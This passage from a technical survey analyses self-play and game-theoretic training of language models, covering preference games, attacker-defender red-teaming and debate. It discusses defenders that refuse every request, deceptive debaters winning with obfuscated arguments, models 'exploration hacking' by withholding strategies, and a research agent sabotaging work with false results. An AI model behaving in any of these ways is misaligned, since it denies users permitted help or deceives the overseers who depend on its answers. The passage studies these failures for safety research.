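The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability. This condition fails if the candidates include gibberish that loses to every sensible answer. The rate also depends on the game and applies only after an initial phase, so engineers can't calculate the stopping time without knowing a good deal about the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also find that the probability of a rarely played answer can grow exponentially from a tiny value. A policy may therefore appear to have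 settled while an answer that will later matter is still too rare to show up in samples.

Chen and colleagues avoid regularisation because it biases the gap. Many other preference methods penalise drift from a reference model, so their guarantees apply only to the penalised game, as with the separable penalties discussed earlier.

### Duality gaps and win rates

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies preference games to image generators and defines the duality gap over a restricted class of opponents, such as policies that can only produce outputs the reference model can produce.

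Chen and colleagues prove bounds on duality gaps, as does *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, but *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) evaluates its models by win rates on public benchmarks. With SPPO, its method raised the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 55.7% to 58.9% on Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

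Such win rates can favour the more exploitable policy. If the baseline in the three-answer example always gives answer B, a policy that always gives A wins 70% of comparisons, while the equilibrium policy wins 50%, as it would against any other baseline.

### Red-teaming and the safety claim

In red-teaming games, an attacker writes prompts intended to make a defender respond harmfully. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a system that trains one model in both roles, using different instructions for each. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and a classifier judges the result.

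In their theoretical version, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe response. The attacker gets the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt (Theorem 1). If one prompt produced an unsafe response, an attacker could always send that prompt, and the defender's reward would be −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

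The proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their responses, and training stops before reaching an exact equilibrium. Exploitability gives a bound that allows for both. The defender can guarantee a payoff of 0 by refusing, and the attacker can prevent it from earning more by sending a harmful request for which no safe response earns more than 0. The value of the game is therefore 0, so a defender with exploitability ε averages at least −ε on every prompt. If no safe response to a prompt earns more than 0, the defender responds unsafely to it with probability at most ε.

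The limit is looser if a safe and helpful response to the prompt would earn 1. Even at an exact equilibrium, the defender could respond unsafely to such a prompt half the time, provided it earned 1 the rest of the time.

On harmful requests, exploitability is therefore the failure rate on the worst prompt, whereas safety benchmarks average over a fixed list of prompts. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, one successful attack raises its exploitability to 1. As with Go programs, the amount of computation an attacker needs to find such a prompt is then a more informative measure.

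In practice, the rewards also include terms for formatting and, for the attacker, for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Liu and colleagues say their theorem covers only the zero-sum part, and they interpret the extra terms as constraints on the players. The attacker's terms depend only on its own text, so they are separable penalties, but they don't constrain real attackers. The defender's formatting penalty can vary with the attacker's prompt, so it falls under the Δ bound.

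### How red-teaming runs stop

Liu and colleagues set a learning-rate schedule of 300 steps but stopped training at step 200, a fixed cutoff that didn't depend on exploitability. The defender's rate of harmless responses against its own attacker had levelled off near 100%, but new attacks still worked. PAIR, a method that refines a prompt over repeated attempts, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8% before training. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. A multi-turn attack is a different game from the one the model trained on, so the X-Teaming result is a weaker test of the original claim.

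The same experiments show why a plateau in training is a poor stopping signal. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks reached near-perfect harmlessness on its training data sooner than the self-play defender did. But it responded harmfully to 51% of prompts on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, compared with 27% for a defender trained by self-play without the extra fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues use in their main version.

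*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender together, finds that its training method tends to make the attacks less diverse, which may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks. A plateau in the attacker's success may therefore mean that the attacker has stopped exploring. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against several different defenders at once and reports that self-play makes defenders more robust to held-out attacks. Held-out attacks are a better stopping test than the training attacker, but a newly trained attacker would be better than either.

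### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that the theoretical game has very different equilibria. In one, the defender refuses every request, and the attacker sends only prompts for which no other response would earn the defender more. In another, the defender gives the best safe response to every prompt and never refuses unnecessarily. Both defenders have an exploitability of 0, so a stopping rule based on exploitability alone would accept either.

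Some reward designs encourage refusal even more. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge scores responses from 1 to 5 and gives the best score to both refusals and safe redirections. A defender that always refuses would therefore earn the highest possible reward on every prompt, even though the paper says that its zero-sum rewards prevent degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve together.

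Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests in training and penalises the model for refusing them. On XSTest's harmless requests that sound harmful, the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 95.6% to 96.3%. But when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it complied with 53% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 94% with reasoning. A stopping rule therefore needs a minimum compliance rate for harmless requests as well as a limit on harmful responses.

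A stricter equilibrium concept also rules out blanket refusal. *MAGIC* (2026) uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing everything is then not an equilibrium strategy if some prompt has a safe response that earns more than a refusal. But self-play trains the defender only on prompts that come up in training, so it gives no particular reason to expect optimal responses to the others.

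### Shared weights and the strength of the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that using one set of weights for both roles weakens the attacker, because a training step that improves the defence also changes the attack. For a small step of size η, the attacker's expected reward changes by about η times the inner product of the two roles' gradients, so the attacker gets weaker if the gradients point in opposing directions. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to avoid prompts it already handles well and settle into what they call self-consistency, where neither role challenges the other much. A falling attack success rate could then reflect a weaker attacker rather than a better defender.

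This argument shows that interference is possible, but not how large it is. Any attacker should abandon prompts that fail, whether or not it shares weights with the defender. The roles also receive different instructions, so one network can learn to behave differently in each.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the interference directly, as the average alignment between the attacker's and defender's gradients. When the two shared weights, the alignment was −0.0083, while chance alone would produce values of around 0.0032 in either direction. With separate weights it was −0.00008, indistinguishable from zero. The conflict in shared weights is real but small, and the measurement doesn't show how much it affects a full training run.

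To separate the roles, La Malfa and colleagues froze the base model and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each role. They compared this with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on two benchmarks:

| Model size and benchmark | Before training | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
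| 3 billion, HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7 billion, WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7 billion, HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14 billion, WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14 billion, HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters did better on all seven measures of harmful requests at 3 billion parameters, but shared weights did better on five of the seven at 14 billion. The shared-weights models improved less in La Malfa and colleagues' tests than in Liu and colleagues', where training cut the 14-billion-parameter model's failures on WildJailbreak from 74% to 37%. La Malfa and colleagues may therefore have compared their method with a weaker version of Self-RedTeam.

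The evidence about attackers is stronger. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests for the same untrained base model. Attackers with shared weights succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion, compared with 35% and 24% for attackers with separate adapters. Both differences are nearly three standard errors. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, the attackers with separate adapters succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and those with shared weights 6%. These matches are harder to interpret because they change both the attacker and the defender.

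With separate adapters, some runs collapsed into nonsense, such as a long series of exclamation marks, and larger models needed careful tuning.

### Task-setting games

In task-setting games, one role writes problems, another solves them, and a program or model checks the solutions. If the writer earned whatever the solver lost, the game would be zero-sum but useless, because the writer could set impossible problems. The game's value to the solver would then be 0, and every solver, however bad, would have an exploitability of 0.

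Designers therefore reward the writer for problems of intermediate difficulty. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, describe a common target of a 50% success rate for the solver. For example, the solver could earn its success rate p, and the writer 1 − 2|p − 1/2|:

| Solver's success rate | Solver's reward | Writer's reward | Sum |
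|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum varies by 1.5, which is more than the solver's range of rewards, so the Δ bound gives no guarantee. Liu, Qi and colleagues say such training is not real self-play, has no Nash equilibrium, and is closer to an automatic curriculum. Every finite game does have an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but in this game an equilibrium doesn't guarantee the solver any particular score on problems the writer doesn't set.

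Ye and colleagues make the game zero-sum again by using regret, the best achievable reward on a prompt minus the solver's reward. The writer is trained to maximise regret and the solver to minimise it. An impossible problem produces no regret, because no solver could earn a higher reward on it. At equilibrium, the solver has the lowest possible worst-case regret. If one solver could achieve the best possible reward on every prompt, the game's value would be zero regret, and a solver's exploitability would be its largest regret on any prompt.

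The best achievable reward is usually unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimate regret as the difference between the best and worst rewards among several sampled responses. Their writer selects prompts with large differences and rewrites them into new variants. The difference is useful for choosing training prompts, but it doesn't bound regret. If every sampled response fails, the difference is 0 even though a better solver might have succeeded. If the solver succeeds 90% of the time on a solvable problem, its regret is only 0.1, but eight samples include both a success and a failure 57% of the time, making the difference 1. A fall in the difference could mean that the solver has mastered the prompts or that it can't solve any of them.

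### When to stop a task-setting run

The solver's success rate on the writer's problems is no better as a stopping signal. If the writer works as intended, the rate stays close to 50% however much the solver improves. The rate is also noisy. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) estimates each problem's difficulty from eight attempts, so the estimate for a problem with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 18 percentage points. If the true rate is 5%, the solver fails all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, and the problem appears impossible.

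Fixed training budgets are common. *Survive or Collapse* trains for up to 700 steps. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) updates one model on the solver's loss plus a weighted loss for the problem-writing role, and returns the model after a preset number of epochs.

Liu, Qi and colleagues propose monitoring how much the model can still learn from the problems it sets itself. This depends on the model as well as the data, since a problem can be too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. They found that the amount of learnable information varied substantially between iterations on three kinds of coding task, so one uninformative iteration is not a good reason to stop training.

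*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that signals from the solver itself, such as the consistency or confidence of its answers, are often miscalibrated. The loop can therefore keep fluent, confident mistakes and discard uncertain answers that would have been informative, which makes the solver more confident but no more accurate.

A held-out set of problems with known answers can detect this. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses such a check for self-play with a model as judge. It trains Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and audits them on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. Neither the judge nor the policy has access to the test answers. If accuracy is around 80%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the audit can reliably detect a drop of a few points. Engineers can stop training when accuracy falls and return to the best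 checkpoint, but they need a second held-out set to estimate that checkpoint's accuracy without selection bias.

Accuracy on held-out problems is an average, so it can hide serious weaknesses. To look for these, evaluators can freeze the solver and train a new writer to write problems that the solver fails. For each problem, the writer must also supply a solution that passes an independent check. If a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the best achievable reward on such a problem is 1, so the solver's regret on that problem equals its failure rate. The highest failure rate found, once confirmed with new attempts, is a lower bound on the solver's worst-case regret.

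### Measuring exploitability in small card games

Small games allow an exact measurement of a language model's exploitability. *NashPG* (2025) shows the procedure for other neural networks. The program records the policy's action probabilities at every information set in Kuhn and Leduc poker, then computes the best response. For a language model, evaluators can do the same in four steps:

1. They describe each information set in a prompt that lists the legal actions.
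2. They read the probability that the model assigns to each action, or estimate it by running the prompt many times.
3. They rescale the probabilities of the legal actions to add up to 1, or decide what an illegal answer costs.
4. They enter the results in a table and compute an exact best response to it.

Kuhn poker requires 12 prompts, and Leduc poker requires 936 in the version used by *StratFormer* (2026). That version distinguishes cards of the same rank, so it needs more prompts than the 288 mentioned earlier. If a model reasons before it acts, evaluators can't read its action probabilities from a single output and have to estimate them from repeated runs. A thousand runs per prompt give each probability a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, but this takes 12,000 runs for Kuhn poker and 936,000 for Leduc. A best response calculated from noisy estimates also exploits the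 noise, so it tends to overstate exploitability. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the response with half of the runs and calculating its payoff with the other half.

*Skill Issue* (2026) gives an idea of what such a table would contain. It measured how small language models play Kuhn poker in different languages. A Gemma model bet with the king at least 92% of the time, almost never bluffed with the jack, and bet with the queen between 42% and 63% of the time.

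Suppose that a model with this style, playing in the first seat, always bets with the king, never with the jack, and half the time with the queen. Its opponent can call any bet with the king and safely fold the queen, because the model never bluffs with the jack. Even if the model plays the rest of the game optimally, it loses 5/36 of a chip per game on average. The value of the first seat is −1/18 of a chip, so this policy's exploitability is at least 1/12 of a chip. The real model's exploitability could be higher or lower, because its betting rates don't give its probabilities at each of the 12 information sets.

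The result would also depend on the prompt, including its language. Gemma's betting rate with the queen was lowest in Malay and highest in Hebrew. Another model, Ministral, folded the king, which can't lose, 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the language. An exploitability figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt in a particular language.

Win rates against fixed opponents cannot replace this calculation, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also warns. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini played as the werewolves, the hidden minority in a game of deception, and won 89% of its games against the other models in a tournament but 37% against itself. Neither figure measures how well it would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

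### Fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling as exploiters

For larger games, *NashPG* trains an exploiter from scratch against each checkpoint for 10,000 updates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) similarly trains opponents against checkpoints of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The paper also tested language models, which followed deterministic bidding rules and generally played as if nobody bluffs. A trained exploiter might learn to take advantage of this pattern.

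In a preference game, evaluators can create an exploiter by fine-tuning a copy of the language model, without a drift penalty, to write answers that the judge prefers to those of the frozen original. They then measure the copy's win rate against the original on new prompts. This win rate minus one half is a lower bound on exploitability.

Best-of-n sampling takes less compute because it needs no training. The evaluator samples n answers from the frozen model, picks the one that does best against a batch of the model's other answers, and tests it against a fresh batch. If the judge ranks all answers consistently and without ties, the best of n answers beats a new one with probability n/(n + 1). With n = 4, the exploiter wins 80% of comparisons, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.3. In this case, the policy is exploitable only because some of its answers are better than others.

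Best-of-n can only find answers that the model already gives. In the three-answer example, best-of-n with five samples wins 52.9% of comparisons against the policy that gives each answer a third of the time, close to the maximum of 53.3%. If the policy always answers A, every sample is A and the exploiter wins exactly half the time, although always answering C would win 60%. A fine-tuned exploiter could learn to answer C, but only if it tries that answer during training.

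Either exploiter can also win by exploiting the judge. If the judge ranks confident mistakes above hesitant correct answers, the best response may be a confident mistake. Training the model to be less exploitable under that judge could then make its answers less accurate.

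## What an approximate equilibrium of debate guarantees

Making a model hard to exploit under a judge improves its accuracy only if accurate answers win. In debate, two models argue about a question that the judge could not answer alone, under rules designed so that the answers are correct at equilibrium. A bound on exploitability then also bounds the share of wrong answers, but this bound is useful only if training comes very close to equilibrium.

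### Debate as a zero-sum game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. One debater answers a question and defends the answer, while the other attacks it. A human judge's verdict sets their rewards, which sum to zero.

In the recursive version, the first debater breaks its answer into smaller claims that together support it. The opponent picks one it considers false, the first debater breaks that one down, and so on until the judge can check the remaining claim directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coding debater traces the function step by step, and the reviewer then disputes a single call to a software library. The judge only has to check which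 version of the library is in use, without reading the rest of the code.

With perfect debaters, the first debater wins exactly when its answer is right. If the answer is wrong, at least one supporting claim is false. The opponent picks a false claim, and this repeats at every level until the judge sees a false statement. This argument assumes that the opponent can find the false claim.

### Obfuscated arguments

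In 2020, Beth Barnes described how this assumption can fail, as it had in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose that x is the product of two very large primes, and the first debater claims that x is prime. It splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly establish with the Miller–Rabin test that x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a feasible time. The opponent therefore knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which. If the first debater splits the range the opponent chooses into ten, and does this once more with the next choice, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a false claim.

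With q claims per level and d levels, a guessing opponent catches the flaw once in q^d debates. The dishonest debater wins nearly all the others, so training reinforces the obfuscation. Debaters of realistic ability could therefore reach an equilibrium in which the answers are wrong.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to give the opponent an easier task. The first debater, the prover, breaks claims down as before but also chooses which one to pursue. The second, the estimator, only has to state how likely the claims are. A debate of depth d goes as follows:

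1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. A computer draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is a number that the designers set in advance. (It has nothing to do with the reference policy, for which earlier sections used the same letter.)
3. The prover says whether the estimator's last probability was too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
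4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The computer draws one combination and works out whether the current claim would be true (1) or false (0).
5. If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's last probability. If it said "too high", it earns the negative of that, and if it said "about right", nothing. The amount is multiplied by 1/ρ^d in the first round, 1/ρ^(d−1) in the second, and so on.
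6. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it.
7. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim. The prover again says whether the estimator's probability was too low or too high, and earns or loses the difference from the judge's verdict, this time at full size.

The estimator always receives the negative of the prover's reward, so the game is zero-sum.

In the example with prime numbers, the estimator gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. It then gives each of the ten ranges a probability of 0.1 of being the only one that contains a factor. These probabilities are consistent, so the first round gives no reward. The prover now picks a range, and the estimator's probability that it contains no factor is 0.9. The true value is either 0 or 1, but the prover can't tell which, so it gains nothing on average by answering "too low" or "too high". The same holds in later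 rounds. The prover's average reward for claiming that x is prime is therefore 0, whereas the correct answer would have given it a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1).

### Stable arguments

The new rules also let the estimator assign a low probability to the conclusion of a sound argument. Suppose a conclusion requires all 100 steps of an argument to be true. If the estimator assumes that exactly one step is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one, it gives each step a 99% probability of being true but gives the conclusion a probability of zero. The protocol therefore only works for arguments whose conclusions remain likely when each step is slightly uncertain.

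Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown of a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρp, however the errors are correlated. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

The argument with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. By contrast, suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so ρ = 4.

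Stability ensures that an honest prover can catch a lying estimator. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, an estimator whose first probability is wrong by e gains e/256 in step 2. The prover can point out the error in the first round, and the estimator then loses e/64. The estimator can avoid this by giving probabilities for the subclaims that support its first statement, but then at least one of them must be wrong by e/4. The prover picks that subclaim, and because second-round errors are weighted by 1/16, the estimator again stands to lose e/64. If it keeps postponing, the last error is e/64, which the judge's check counts in full. Whenever the lie is exposed, the estimator loses four times what it gained.

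### How close training has to come

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 guarantees that an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, if the prover can answer every subclaim in its breakdown and the breakdown is ρ-stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

Soundness covers every prover, including dishonest ones with unstable arguments. If a prover answers a fraction P of questions correctly, some estimator can hold its average payoff to at most

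P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator grows.

Together, the two halves turn the prover's exploitability, e, into a bound on its accuracy. Suppose that provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. By completeness, the value of the game to the prover is then at least about (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). Against the estimator from the soundness half, the trained prover earns at least this value minus e, and at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Therefore

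P ≥ 1 − 2ε − ρ^(d+1)(e + η)

Theorem 6.2 states the result for an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover first commits to a policy and the estimator then responds to it. If each is within α of its best possible payoff under this order of play, the prover's exploitability is at most 2α. If η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and α < η, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

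For ρ = 4, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.02, α must be below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008, to guarantee more than 90% correct answers. At depth 6, it must be below about 0.000001. The payoff for honest play shrinks at the same rate:

| ρ | Depth | Average payoff for honest play | Tolerance for over 90% correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0039 | 0.00008 |
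| 4 | 6 | 0.00006 | 0.000001 |

Current training methods don't come this close even in small games. Fan and Farina's best policies for the hidden version of Hex, where payoffs range from −1 to 1, had a measured exploitability of about 0.08, a thousand times the tolerance in the third row. When policies miss the tolerance, the theorem no longer guarantees that the answers are right, although they may be.

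The conditions on the questions are just as strict. In the third row, provability and stability may each fail on at most one question in 12,800. The numbers are worse for long deductive arguments. A proof of about a million steps can be split in half 20 times, and each half must be correct, so ρ is 2 and honest play earns about one two-millionth of a point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs and using their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

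The soundness half doesn't show how to train the estimator. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting any difference the prover could detect between the estimator's probabilities and the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so engineers cannot run this procedure. Its size can also be enormous. The estimator is a circuit that may consult the prover's policy at every step, with a size on the order of

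q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

for a question of n bits. With ten subclaims per round and the numbers from the third row, this is about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ times n. A trained estimator may need far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every prover update, so that the prover always learns against a near-best response. Their theorems cover a single prover policy, so the soundness proof would need to be extended to apply to the average policy in a regret bound.

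### No-regret algorithms for debate

Multiplicative weights must update a weight for every strategy, and in a debate, every possible text is a strategy. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) count N = 2^n possible responses of length n, where n can be in the hundreds or thousands. They replace the list of weights with an oracle, a procedure that takes the opponent's past play and returns the best response to it.

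An exact oracle isn't enough, because a player who always chooses the best response to the past is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent could work out every move in advance. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, in general, no efficient algorithm can avoid regret of order √N with such an oracle. They therefore use a smooth oracle, which adds a random number to each strategy's total before choosing the highest. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader calls this oracle once per round and keeps expected regret on the order of √(T ln N).

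This bound leaves out a constant. With the constant for multiplicative weights, n = 1,000 and payoffs between 0 and 1, reaching a duality gap of 0.01 takes about 14 million rounds. With payoffs between −1 and 1, reaching 0.00008 takes about 900 billion rounds, and each round calls the oracle.

This paper and *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) also limit stronger kinds of regret. Internal regret is what a player could have gained by replacing one strategy with another each time they used it, and swap regret allows a separate replacement for every strategy. *The Hidden Game Problem* assumes a small hidden set of r strategies that always earn more than all the others, as grammatical sentences might earn more than random strings of words. Its algorithm starts with one strategy and repeatedly adds best responses, much like double oracle. The algorithm's swap regret is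 on the order of √(T r³ log r), regardless of how many strategies lie outside the set, and its ordinary regret stays low even when no such set exists.

Low swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium in games whose rewards don't sum to a constant. In a zero-sum debate, ordinary regret already bounds the duality gap, so stronger guarantees such as low swap regret don't let training stop earlier.

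The main obstacle is that the oracle requires exact best responses, which nobody can compute for language models. If engineers could compute them, they could measure exploitability directly. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of adding noise to debates between language models, and report better outcomes than the baselines in some settings. These experiments support using noise, but they don't test the regret bound.

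### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Engineers can't observe the distance from equilibrium directly, but they can record the prover's payoffs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the prover's expected payoff can be used to tell whether training has succeeded. An honest prover with stable arguments can get 1/ρ^(d+1), while a prover that often answers wrongly should get less.

The second half of this claim depends on the estimator. Suppose that the trained estimator is within α of a best response to the prover, and that the prover's average payoff is m. The soundness half says that some estimator would hold the prover to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. The trained estimator does at most α worse, so m ≤ P/ρ^(d+1) + η + α. Solving for the accuracy gives

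P ≥ ρ^(d+1) (m − η − α)

This bound requires neither provability nor stability. With ρ = 4, a depth of 3, the full honest payoff of 0.0039, and η and α both equal to 0.00008, it guarantees that at least 96% of the answers are correct. If α is 0.004 instead, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing about accuracy, even though the prover's payoff is the same. This happens if an estimator misses just 0.4% of a point per debate.

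A payoff above the honest level is a warning sign. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an average payoff of 0.05 would mean that α is at least 0.046 minus η. The estimator is then far from a best response, and the prover may be winning with false arguments. A stopping rule that waits for the prover's payoff to rise above a threshold could therefore end training while the prover is winning this way.

The payoff can be at the right level either because the prover is accurate and the estimator is good, or because the prover is inaccurate and the estimator is poor. To rule out the second case, engineers need an upper bound on α, but further training gives only a lower bound, as it does with other exploiters.

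Measuring the payoff also takes many debates. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.2 billion to estimate m to within 0.00008 with 95% confidence, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, as the paper defines them. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, the rewards from all steps can add up to 1.33 in either direction, slightly outside that range, which raises the number of debates to about 2.1 billion. Even with this precision, the accuracy bound is uncertain by 2 percentage points.

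Far fewer debates can be enough if payoffs vary little. Suppose that the estimator is always certain and right, and that the prover answers 90% of questions correctly and gains nothing in later rounds. Each debate's payoff is then either 1/256 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.0012, and by the usual normal approximation, about 860 debates are enough. If the estimator instead gives the last subclaim a probability of 0.9, and the prover can only guess the direction of the error, the judge's check alone has a standard deviation of 0.3, which raises the requirement to about 57 million debates. Replacing the computer's random draws with their expected values removes some noise, but not the noise from the judge's verdict.

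The smaller sample can also miss rare events. If the prover wins an extra point in one debate out of 12,800, its average payoff rises by the full tolerance of 0.00008. A sample of 860 debates would miss such wins entirely 93% of the time, and the low variance in that sample would make the estimate look precise.

### From local convergence to a global equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examine what else a developer would have to show. The sketch comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, an agent carries out AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

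1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim needs a result like Theorem 6.2. To support the first claim, Buhl and colleagues begin with local convergence. Engineers observe that further training brings little improvement and check that the outputs look reasonable, which suggests a local equilibrium. The case then has to show that no large change of policy would help either debater.

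Buhl and colleagues admit that the evidence for this step is weak. Small Stackelberg games that fit in a table can be solved efficiently, but that is little evidence about training a large neural network. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies during training so that they are not reinforced. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. Its reward would then level off as it does at a real equilibrium.

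They call the focus on exploration hacking mostly a hunch, and say they have no good evidence that training won't simply get stuck in a poor local solution. The experiments with game agents are a reason to take that possibility at least as seriously. KataGo and the simulated robots had large weaknesses that self-play failed to remove, and there is no sign that they were avoiding better strategies on purpose.

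The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't forgoing high rewards. Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to obtain robust ones. They suggest training a model to predict the returns from further exploration, or taking the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate what more training should achieve. They expect that new methods for inspecting a model's internals will also be needed.

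### Freezing the prover and training the estimator

One option Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it, which requires only ordinary training. If the prover's reward doesn't fall significantly, they would count this as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking.

Suppose that the prover in prover-estimator debate earns 0.0038 per debate. If the estimator were perfect, the payoff bound would suggest an accuracy of about 97%. After further training, the estimator limits the prover to 0.0020, so the original estimator was at least 0.0018 short of a best response. Even if the new estimator is perfect, the payoff now guarantees only 51% accuracy, before subtracting η.

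If the payoff instead stays close to 0.0039 (1/256) and the estimator is close to a best response, the prover has almost nothing left to gain, because no prover can earn more than 1/256 plus η against the best estimator. The test is therefore informative about the prover, even though only the estimator is training. A payoff that settles at a low level is ambiguous, because the prover may be holding back or the questions may have no stable arguments for it to find.

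The estimator can also fail to explore. In the safety case, the same model plays both roles, so an estimator that starts from that model may avoid the same counterarguments the model did. As with other exploiters, engineers should start some estimators from a different model. They should also run the reverse test, freezing the estimator and training the prover, in case the prover has better strategies it never tried.

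### Errors that remain at equilibrium

Even a global equilibrium guarantees correct answers only if the judge's final checks are right and the breakdown into subclaims is sound. Buhl and colleagues list several ways these conditions could fail. People may share biases that the prover learns to use. A prover might define a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice. Some true conclusions may come from long experience and have no convincing step-by-step argument, so the protocol would reject them.

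In the safety case, debate training continues after deployment on the agent's real answers and actions, to maintain the error rate. Passing a stopping test would therefore allow deployment to begin but wouldn't end training.

The fourth claim limits how many errors are acceptable. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions per run and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. An average error rate of 1% allows an average of five bad actions per run, but the agent could concentrate them so that up to a quarter of the runs contain 20 and the rest contain none. Theorem 6.2 also bounds only an average over questions. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% in the earlier example would require α to be below 0.000008, a tenth of the previous tolerance.

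Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. It is also meant only for settings where a few errors do little damage. If one wrong action could be catastrophic, neither a low average error rate nor later retraining would be enough.

### When the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes made during training, whereas the guarantees so far describe the end of training. In its model, the debaters know a set of rules the judge might use to evaluate arguments, but not which one the judge uses. In each round, a proposer answers a question, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer.

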